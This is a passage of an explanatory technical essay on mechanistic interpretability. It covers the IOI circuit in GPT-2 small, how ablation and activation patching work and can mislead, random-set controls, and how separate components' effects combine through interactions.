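# When Circuits and Features Studied in Isolation Predict the Behaviour of the Whole Network

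## What is a circuit or feature, and how is one studied apart from its network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Developers choose a training procedure rather than designing these computations themselves. The procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), and researchers have to work out afterwards what the trained network computes. They usually pick out a part of the network, find out what it does, and use that to explain something the whole network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. The paper's standard is that someone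 understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal.

Studying a part on its own makes that standard harder to meet. In the network, a part gets its input from other parts, and its output matters only through how later parts use it. An account of the part alone is useful if the part does the same thing in the intact model, with nothing removed or replaced. Most of the detailed evidence on this comes from small language models, especially GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

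### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next.

It begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The stream then passes through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Every head and every MLP reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. If h(i,j) is the output of head j in layer i, and m(i) the output of that layer's MLP, the stream x changes like this:

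x(i+1) = x(i) + h(i,1) + … + h(i,12) + m(i)

The residual stream is a running sum of the original embedding and everything the components have written so far. It does no processing of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that information a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component's output cancels it.

An MLP passes each position's vector separately through a layer of simple units, or neurons. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for every position up to that one, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. A head "attends to" a token when that token gets a large weight. The head then uses the weights to mix the value vectors from those positions and writes a transformed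 version of the mix into the stream. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the query and key matrices (QK), which determine where a head attends, from the output and value matrices (OV), which determine what it writes, given where it attends.

Before each attention layer and each MLP reads the stream, and once more at the very end, the model normalises it. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned linear transformation. The division step is

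LN(x) = (x − x̄) / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average and the sum runs over all the entries. Everything in the stream affects the denominator, so the amount by which the model scales one component's contribution depends partly on what the others have written. After the last normalisation, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

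A model converts logits, its scores for possible answers, into probabilities with an exponential function, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. Researchers therefore often measure a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus a competing answer's. A difference of zero means the two answers are equally probable, and a difference of 3.56 means the correct answer is about 35 times as probable as the other.

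### Components, circuits and features

A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can change separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. A circuit is a subset of the components and their connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. The term comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a set of features plus the weighted connections between them in the original network. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, the numbers the layer's neurons produce for a given input. For example, they found features in the image model InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle.

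Researchers often treat features as directions rather than single neurons because many neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads and conclude that a network's architectural parts are not its natural units.

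A common response is to learn the features with a sparse autoencoder. This small auxiliary network rewrites an activation vector x as a longer list of feature activations, f = ReLU(W·x + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds x approximately from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the total activation of the features, which favours describing each input with few of them. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that the learned list is not guaranteed to contain the concept a researcher is looking for. Sharkey and colleagues count the weak theoretical foundations of decomposition methods among the field's open problems. For both reasons, any list of a network's features is a hypothesis about how the network divides into parts.

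*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit with coarser nodes, each of which is a whole attention head. This circuit has become the field's standard example.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model has to complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name. Here the right name is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject of the second clause. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such prompts. The right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's on 99.3% of them, and the average difference across all prompts was 3.56.

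A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups, implement roughly this procedure.

On the example prompt, the circuit starts at "went", the token after the first "John", where two previous-token heads attend back one token and copy in information about "John". At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Four induction heads get similar information indirectly. They attend from the second "John" to "went", which they can find because the previous-token heads have marked it as the token after "John". Researchers first described induction heads as continuing repeated sequences by predicting that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. In this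 circuit, their output indicates where the first "John" is and that the name is a repeat.

The remaining groups operate at the final token, "to", where the model predicts the next word. Four S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) attend mainly to the second "John" and copy the information that earlier heads wrote there to the final token, where it changes the queries of the name mover heads. The three name movers then attend less to either "John" and more to "Mary" (with an average attention weight of 0.59), and they copy the name they attend to into the output. Two negative name mover heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid large penalties when it is wrong. The last group, eight backup name mover heads, takes over the copying when an experimenter removes the regular name movers.

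The circuit Wang and colleagues studied contains only attention heads. They left the MLPs, normalisation and embeddings running throughout, so even when the circuit runs "alone", much of the original network runs with it. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task.

GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models in 2022 and is now outdated, but researchers keep returning to this circuit because they know more about it than about almost any other. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it "the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model", citing its discovery by hand and the detailed roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to its heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, test a method for finding backup heads by checking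 its results against the ones already known in this circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong and reports an accuracy of 79.7%, far below 99.3%, probably because its scoring is stricter. "Mary" can outscore "John" and still lose to a third word, and Wang and colleagues found that the right name got only 49% of the probability on average.

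### Ways of isolating a part

The most literal way to isolate a circuit is to disable everything else. Wang and colleagues define the circuit's own output on a prompt as what the model produces when they knock out every head outside the circuit. They do this separately at each token position, so a duplicate-token head, for instance, stays active only at the second "John". This leaves 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position active. Knocking out, or ablating, a head means replacing its output with something uninformative. They use the head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, because later components may rely on its typical output, which a zero would also remove. If the circuit is sufficient for the task, its scores on IOI prompts should be close to those of the intact model on the same prompts.

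An experimenter can also leave the whole model running and change only the part. In activation patching, the experimenter records a component's output on one prompt and inserts it while the model processes another. Noising inserts activations from a prompt without the needed information into a normal run, and denoising does the reverse. Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition heads with outputs from sentences where Mary and John had swapped roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Such an experiment supports the prediction that the intact model's answer would flip if these heads carried different information and the rest of the input stayed the same. Path patching changes only what one head passes to chosen receivers, while the other heads stay frozen. Wang and colleagues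 used it to trace the circuit backwards from the output.

Other methods read a part's function from its weights, without running it in its usual setting. Olah and colleagues found that the weights connecting an earlier curve detector in InceptionV1 to a later one are laid out in the shape of the curve. When they set weights by hand to the same design, the result behaved much like the original. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name early in the model, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and converted the product into logits. This simulates a head that attends perfectly to the name. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, against under 20% for an average head. Weights are attractive evidence because they support predictions about inputs that nobody has tried. But this test predicts only what a head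 will write if it attends to a name, and whether it does depends on the S-Inhibition heads.

When a network's weights are too hard to interpret directly, researchers train a substitute with more readable parts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a replacement model by swapping a language model's MLPs for learned, sparsely active features. They tested their largest replacement for an 18-layer model on varied prompts that the original got right without being very confident, and the two models had the same most likely next token on 50% of them. The most ambitious prediction drawn from a substitute is that the connections between its features correspond to steps in the original's computation. If they do, pushing the original's activations along one feature's direction should change other features, and the output, in the way the substitute's connections imply.

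### Near-decomposability

All of these methods require some reason to think that a part behaves much the same by itself as it does alongside the other parts. Herbert Simon described the general condition in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), decades before anyone applied it to transformers. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are "weak, but not negligible".

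Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, then after several hours the temperature within each room is nearly even, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon put the rates of heat flow between cubicles in a matrix. With the cubicles grouped by room, the large numbers sit in blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. In the short run, each subsystem of such a system behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, its behaviour depends on theirs only in an aggregate way, so in the building one thermometer per room is enough.

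One can therefore study parts separately to the extent that they are weakly coupled. Simon conceded that very few conceivable systems meet this condition, but insisted that such systems are far from rare in nature. His theorems concern systems that settle over time, and although a transformer computing one token has no short and long run in that sense, the condition still applies to it.

Whether the condition holds has to be measured model by model, because a transformer's design does not settle it. Any component can read what any earlier component wrote, and the strength of the link depends on how the earlier one's output weights line up with the later one's input weights. Elhage and colleagues note that heads operate on small subspaces of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and could easily write to separate ones and not interact. They also expect the stream's dimensions to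 be in high demand, because halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber those dimensions by about 100 to one. In the IOI circuit, the coupling between the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers is plainly strong, so these heads look like cubicles in the same room, and the whole circuit is a better candidate for a room.

### Output faithfulness and mechanistic faithfulness

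Researchers call an explanation "faithful" in two senses that are easy to confuse. One is output faithfulness, which is how closely the outputs of a circuit run alone match those of the intact model. Wang and colleagues measure it as the gap between the model's average logit difference and the circuit's. The model's average is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's value.

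Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the steps inside a circuit or replacement model match the steps inside the intact model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list through different steps. He also trained a sparse replacement model to imitate a small network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. One particular list, with ones in its first three places and zeros elsewhere, kept recurring in the training data. The replacement model developed a feature for that whole list, which the original network does not have, because using one feature instead of three lowered its sparsity penalty. Such a replacement model can look accurate on the training data but may behave differently on other inputs.

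Ameisen and colleagues face the same problem at full scale. For any single prompt, they can add correction terms that make the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly, but they warn that matching outputs do not guarantee the same mechanism. To test whether the mechanisms match, they perturb both models in the same way and compare how they respond.

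## What do ablation and patching measure?

Ablation and patching both replace a component's output and measure how much a score, such as the logit difference, changes. The change depends on the component, the replacement value, the prompt, and what every other component computes during the run, so two correctly run experiments on the same component can give different results.

### Choosing a replacement value

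Zero ablation tests whether the model can still do the task when a component's output is set to zero. It is the easiest kind of ablation to run, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the rest of the network. Zero ablation removes the constant part of the component's output as well as any information about the prompt, and the drop in performance doesn't show which of the two mattered.

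In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested twelve selected MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while setting twelve random neurons to zero did almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions barely changed the margin. Their activations were nearly constant across questions (a typical deviation of 0.12, against a typical size of 2.53), so despite the effect of zeroing them, there is no sign that they stored information about specific capitals such as Paris.

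Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes the variation between prompts but keeps the constant part, so it tests whether the model needs the output to vary. The average can be a value the component never produces. For example, if a head writes one vector when Mary comes first in the sentence and the opposite vector when John does, the average is close to zero. The result also depends on which prompts are averaged, because the average retains whatever they have in common.

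Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. The replacement is something the component actually produces, but it carries information about the wrong prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the loss of the right information "deletion" and the arrival of misleading information "spoofing". Resample ablation measures their combined effect, not how much damage each one does. The choice of the other prompt also matters. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) at first drew replacements without matching the set of answer labels. Correcting this changed one circuit's score in a Qwen model from +0.49 to −0.28.

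Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, tries to reduce spoofing as far as possible. It replaces component A with the constant that does the least damage on the task:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(x; A = a), M(x) ) ]

M(x) is the intact model's output on prompt x, M(x; A = a) is its output with component A fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. If a is the constant that minimizes the average of L over prompts, no other replacement chosen without looking at the prompt can do less damage on average. This includes random replacements, because their expected damage is an average of the damage done by each constant they might take, which cannot be lower than the damage done by the best constant.

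On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did much less damage than the other methods. For the median component, the damage was 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage the other methods measure. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without prompt-specific information from a component. It doesn't show whether the model ever works that way, because the method fits the constant to the task, and the constant need not be a value the component would produce.

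All of this assumes that the code removes the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was meant to zero single heads in GPT-2 small. The program zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all twelve heads, so it removed a bit of every head. On a simple copying task, its measured effects had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

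### Noising, denoising and path patching

Activation patching replaces the arbitrary value with one from a second prompt that the experimenter designed. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this by taking a component's output on "The Eiffel Tower is in", inserting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checking whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

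If the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean prompt (the one that calls for the behaviour under study) and the other is the corrupted prompt, this is denoising. It tests for sufficiency, meaning whether the clean value at this one place is enough to restore the behaviour when everything else is corrupted. Noising is the reverse and tests for necessity, meaning whether the behaviour survives without that clean value. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends running both, because researchers often take a change in output under patching to mean that the patched components are "the mechanism", which sufficiency alone does not establish.

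The two tests give opposite answers in ordinary circumstances. Suppose two heads each carry the name of the city and later components need only one copy. Denoising either head restores "Paris", but noising either head alone has no effect. If later components instead need both copies, noising either head breaks the behaviour, but denoising either one alone doesn't restore it. An experimenter who ran only one of the tests would miss both heads in one of these networks.

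For the same reason, a patch that changes nothing is hard to interpret, since the relevant information may be encoded both in the patched component and elsewhere. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, overlooks this possibility when it takes an unchanged output to mean that the information was encoded elsewhere. Patching also cannot detect anything the two prompts share. A component that represents "the answer is a city" has much the same output on both landmark prompts, so swapping that output has no effect, however much the model relies on it.

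Path patching, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes it, restricts the routes by which a replacement can influence the score. In the version used for the IOI circuit, the experimenter first stores every head's output on both the clean and the corrupted prompt. The experimenter then reruns the clean prompt with the corrupted output in one sending head, holds the other heads at their clean outputs, and records the inputs that the chosen receiving heads would get. Finally, the experimenter runs the clean prompt again, inserts only those recorded inputs, and lets everything after the receivers recompute.

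The result shows whether the sender affects the output through those receivers when the other heads are held fixed. It doesn't show how much that route matters in the intact model, where a change in the sender would also change the heads in between, and the receivers would get all of those changes at once.

### When sufficiency and necessity come apart

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved that sufficiency under patching and necessity under ablation depend on different quantities. The proof concerns a simplified network that chooses between two answers by the sign of a score, to which each component adds its own term. Write c(A) for a component's term on prompt A and c(B) for its term on prompt B. Then:

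- copying the component's output from A into a run on B changes B's score by c(A) − c(B)
- deleting the component on B changes B's score by −c(B)

Patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between two prompts, while deletion measures its contribution on one prompt. The size of one doesn't limit the size of the other. In Khemais's example, two components each contribute +1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, and nothing else contributes, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching one component from A into B gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting one component on B gives −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Patching either component is therefore enough to flip the answer on B, but neither component is necessary for the original answer, even though no component adjusts to make up for a missing one.

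In the reverse case, a component has the same large term on both prompts. Patching it doesn't change the score, but deleting it can change the score a lot, as Yavuz found with the twelve neurons. The same arithmetic explains why the type of ablation matters so much. Mean ablation changes the score by the component's average term minus c(B), so it measures a contrast, as patching does, and only zero ablation measures the level.

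Khemais also looked for this in small transformers trained on an artificial recall task. In one of them, patching the first-layer MLP's output changed the answer on 85% of prompt pairs, but ablating the weights that feed the same output left 57% of answers correct. The two results are not perfectly comparable, because the ablation removed only certain directions that Khemais had estimated from data, not the full weights. The theorem also assumes that the terms add up, which is only approximately true in real networks with normalisation.

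There can also be more than one sufficient set. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar. Patching twelve neurons with their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" was often enough to make the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve in three models with one to two billion parameters. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

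### Activations the model never produces

Patching, like ablation, can put a network in a state that no prompt would produce. Each inserted value comes from a real run, but the combination of values may not occur in any run. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. If patching combines the first neuron's value from the point (r, 0) with the second neuron's value from the point (0, r), the result is (r, r), which lies outside the disc at distance r√2 from its centre.

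They also measured the problem in trained language models, where three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching learned directions.

Such a shift is often harmless. If the next weight matrix maps the shift to zero, the layer's output does not change. Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious when it activates a "hidden pathway", meaning a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs but can affect the output. They built a small network in which one hidden unit is off for every natural example of classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B examples makes the network classify it as A. An experimenter would hope for this result, but it occurs only because the silent unit has switched on, so it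 shows nothing about how the network recognises class A.

### Dormant pathways and the dispute over them

Makelov and colleagues had already described a version of this problem for patches to a subspace, where the experimenter changes a component's activation along one direction and leaves the rest alone. If v is a direction of length one, and p(A) and p(B) are the amounts of v in the activations on prompts A and B, the patch is

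patched activation on B = activation on B + (p(A) − p(B)) · v

The problem arises when v mixes two unrelated directions. The activation along the first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The activation along the second could affect the output but does not normally differ between the prompts. Patching along v adds part of the difference along the first direction to the activation along the second.

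Their toy network shows how this can mislead. It has three hidden units, with H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x, and its output is 2·H2 + H3, which always equals x. All the information reaches the output through H3. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch from a run on x = 5, along the direction that mixes H1 and H2 equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching H3 would give the same output, but here H3 has not changed, and the effect comes through H2, which is normally zero on every input.

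Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to GPT-2 small. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answers. In an MLP layer, they found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names in the IOI task, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream that did encode the order, and confirmed it with further experiments on the circuit, so they do not reject the method altogether.

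Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by keeping only the part that can affect the output through the output weights, and checking whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues applied this test to H3, the true carrier in the toy network, and the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so a correct direction also fails the test. They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because the MLP patches produced the expected name on at most 4.2% of prompts. In their view, it is normal in distributed representations for a direction to overlap partly with directions that don't affect the output.

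The reply seriously weakens the test and the GPT-2 evidence, but it does not change the arithmetic of the toy network. Someone who trusted the patch there would conclude that H2 plays a role that it does not play on any real input.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, have the best evidence on how often this happens in real models. In four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts. On a task that required "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes ran mainly through the planted pathways when these were of kinds that push individual neurons outside their usual range. Training a direction to produce the right answer evidently favours whichever route is easiest. Measuring how far a patched activation lay from its nearest natural neighbours did not help identify the successes that used a planted pathway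 on this task, because they were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

The problem was much rarer in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. For patches to the whole residual stream at one position, the figure was zero. Liu and Chen also checked the test's sensitivity. It detected 80–94% of the planted cases in which single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and the combination was unusual. Whole-stream patches therefore seem fairly safe from the problem of out-of-range neurons, but nobody yet has a reliable test for unusual combinations.

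### Comparing the damage with matched random changes

A drop in performance may also reflect the size of the disturbance. The usual control is to remove the same number of components at random. Huang chose the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most hurt the copying task, then tested them on new examples. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability itself by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random sets of five had as large an effect as the chosen five.

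Other selected sets are harder to distinguish from random ones. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared 16 sets of neurons, each identified as carrying a concept, with 320 random sets of equal size. At the end of training, only eight of the 16 did more damage when ablated than every random set. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected neurons in the language model BERT for detecting text from six AI generators. For five of the six, mean-ablating the selected neurons lowered the detector's accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, hardly more than the 0.00 to 0.06 points for random neurons.

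Random control sets also need care, because they can overlap with the group being tested. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. Removing the group destroyed 97.1% of the effect under study. Removing random heads from the same layers destroyed 90.5%, while removing an equally large random set from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%. The group was so large that the same-layer control had to include 222 of the group's own heads, so its result could hardly have been different.

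*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses a stricter control in image classifiers. Mean-ablating a block adds its average output minus its actual output to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia shuffled the entries of this difference vector and added it at the same place, which keeps the size of the disturbance but breaks its link to what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled versions did almost the same damage, differing by an average of 0.016 percentage points of accuracy against average damage of 0.34 points. In another image model, DeiT-Small, real ablations were worse than shuffled ones by up to 4.2 points, so the control can detect when a block's content matters. Most of the damage from ablating single blocks in MambaVision therefore seems to come from where the disturbance is added, and ranking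 blocks by that damage would mostly rank them by how fragile their positions are.

Even when ablating a set of heads has a larger effect than ablating any random set tested, the effect may not be specific to the task being studied. Ablating Huang's five heads also hurt performance on an unrelated arithmetic task. The additional effect on copying was only weakly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger repeat (p = 0.274).

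### Lesions in a fully understood chip

An effect can be large, repeatable and specific to one task and still give the wrong idea of what a part does. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made this point in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by simulating the MOS 6502, a fully understood 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours. They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

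A little under half of the transistors had no effect when disabled, and a similar number stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped exactly one game. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders and registers, and a fault in them stops one game but not another because the two programs use those parts differently. The usual logic of lesion studies would wrongly label them "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

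The mistake was to name a part after the behaviour that failed without it. No random control would have caught this, because the effects were real. Training may well produce parts in a neural network that specialise more than a microprocessor's transistors do, but Jonas and Kording could not have determined from the lesion results alone which kind of system they had.

### What a positive or a null result supports

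A positive result supports a claim about dependence. It shows that, on the prompts tested and with the rest of the model in a particular state, replacing the component's output with a particular value changed the chosen score more than comparable changes elsewhere did. If the replacement was zero, the model may depend only on a constant part of that output. If it came from another prompt, the model responds to some difference between the two prompts at that point, provided that the patch did not activate a pathway the model normally doesn't use. We need further evidence to say what the component computes, such as how its output varies with the input and how later components use it. Huang therefore claims only that removing the five heads hurts copying, not that they carry it out.

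A null result supports even less, and it supports nothing if the score could not have moved. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. It got 99.5% right on the copying task, where removing a component could make the model much less confident without changing any answer, an effect that log-probabilities would show but accuracy would miss. It also helps to decide beforehand what would count as no effect. Kousar and Zia set a margin of 0.10 percentage points and then checked that their whole confidence interval fell inside it.

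With a suitable score and margin, a null result means that the model can do without the component's usual output when everything else stays in place. The component may still be in use, because others may hold the same information or make up for its loss. Removing a single attention block from the smallest MambaVision model lowers its score by half a percentage point on average, but removing all six lowers it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate losses.

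## When do the effects of separate components add up?

The effects of separate components add up when each one contributes the same amount to the score regardless of the state of the others. A researcher can then measure components one at a time and sum the results. When this condition fails, as it did for the attention blocks in MambaVision, the measured effect of a component also depends on the state of the rest of the network.

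Vaidyanathan and colleagues study this with causal mediation analysis, a statistical method epidemiologists use to work out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is the prompt, the intermediate step is one component's output, and the effect is a change in a score such as the logit difference.

### What noising and denoising each measure

Call the clean prompt a, the corrupted prompt a′, the component M and the score Y. The analysis needs four runs of the model:

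- Y(a), the clean prompt with nothing changed
- Y(a′), the corrupted prompt with nothing changed
- Y(a, M(a′)), the clean prompt with M's output taken from the corrupted one (noising)
- Y(a′, M(a)), the corrupted prompt with M's output taken from the clean one (denoising)

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is what noising costs, and the pure indirect effect (PIE) is what denoising gains:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

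PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Both experiments move the same component between the same two values. They differ only in what the rest of the model is processing meanwhile, which is the clean prompt for the NIE and the corrupted prompt for the PIE. The interaction term (INT) is the difference between them:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

Therefore, NIE = PIE + INT. In the simplified network that Khemais analysed, each component adds its own term to the score, so noising and denoising give the same number and INT is zero.

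In a transformer, "the rest of the model" includes whatever was already in the residual stream when M wrote to it, plus the output of the other heads in M's layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this M's bypass. Every component has one, because the stream carries earlier information past each layer. Later components read the sum of M's output and the bypass, and their response to one can depend on the other, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that INT is zero.

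The names can confuse readers of older work. The follow-up paper *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that Judea Pearl originally called the quantity named PIE here the natural indirect effect, while the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls the other quantity the total indirect effect.

Both numbers are correct for the context in which they are measured. The NIE is what the intact model would lose if M behaved as it does on the corrupted prompt, and the PIE is what M's clean output adds when everything else lacks the relevant information. Predictions can go wrong when a researcher treats either number as a fixed property of the component and uses it to predict the component's effect in another context.

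### Sum, maximum and product

Suppose a network has two components, M and N, where N represents the rest of the model. Each component outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The effects of M depend on how the network combines the two outputs into a score.

| Score | Both 0 | Only M is 1 | Only N is 1 | Both 1 | PIE of M | NIE of M | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M + N | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
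| max(M, N) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| M × N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The PIE is the "only M" column minus the "both 0" column, and the NIE is the "both 1" column minus the "only N" column. M and its output are identical in all three networks, but its effect differs. With the sum, turning M on adds 1 whether N is on or off. With the maximum, it adds 1 if N is off and nothing if N is on. With the product, it adds nothing if N is off and 1 if N is on, because the product is 0 unless both are on.

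When the outputs are 0 or 1, the maximum is a logical OR and the product is a logical AND. These are the same two structures as in the earlier example of two heads that each carried the name of a city. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses them to explain why noising and denoising find different components.

An AND structure can also combine different kinds of components in successive layers. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If both words are missing from the corrupted prompt, denoising the head has no effect, because "Peace" is still absent. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, because its clean output already reflects both words. The head therefore has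 a PIE of zero, although the intact model cannot produce the answer without it. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example of the same structure, borrowed from Pearl, in which a drug activates a protein and the two attack a disease only jointly. The whole benefit of the treatment therefore comes from interaction.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn these distinctions into a search method in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They add a third kind of structure, the ADDER, for inputs whose effects sum. They then search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. They classify a connection found only by noising as part of an AND, one found only by denoising as part of an OR, and one found by both as part of an ADDER. In their experiments, ORs mostly joined backup paths for a single function, and ANDs joined paths for different functions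 that were all necessary. They also show that a search for the smallest circuit with the right output discards all but one input of each OR, because one is enough to reproduce the output.

The classification depends on the two searches being equally strict. If one search keeps weaker connections than the other, some ADDERs will look like ANDs or ORs. Real components also produce graded outputs, and INT can take any value, so the gates are best treated as reference points.

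### The curvature bound

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on how large INT can be. Let Ψ be the function that computes the final score from the residual stream at the point where M writes to it. Let δM be the difference between M's clean and corrupted outputs, and δB the corresponding difference in the bypass. The stream's values in the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram with sides δM and δB.

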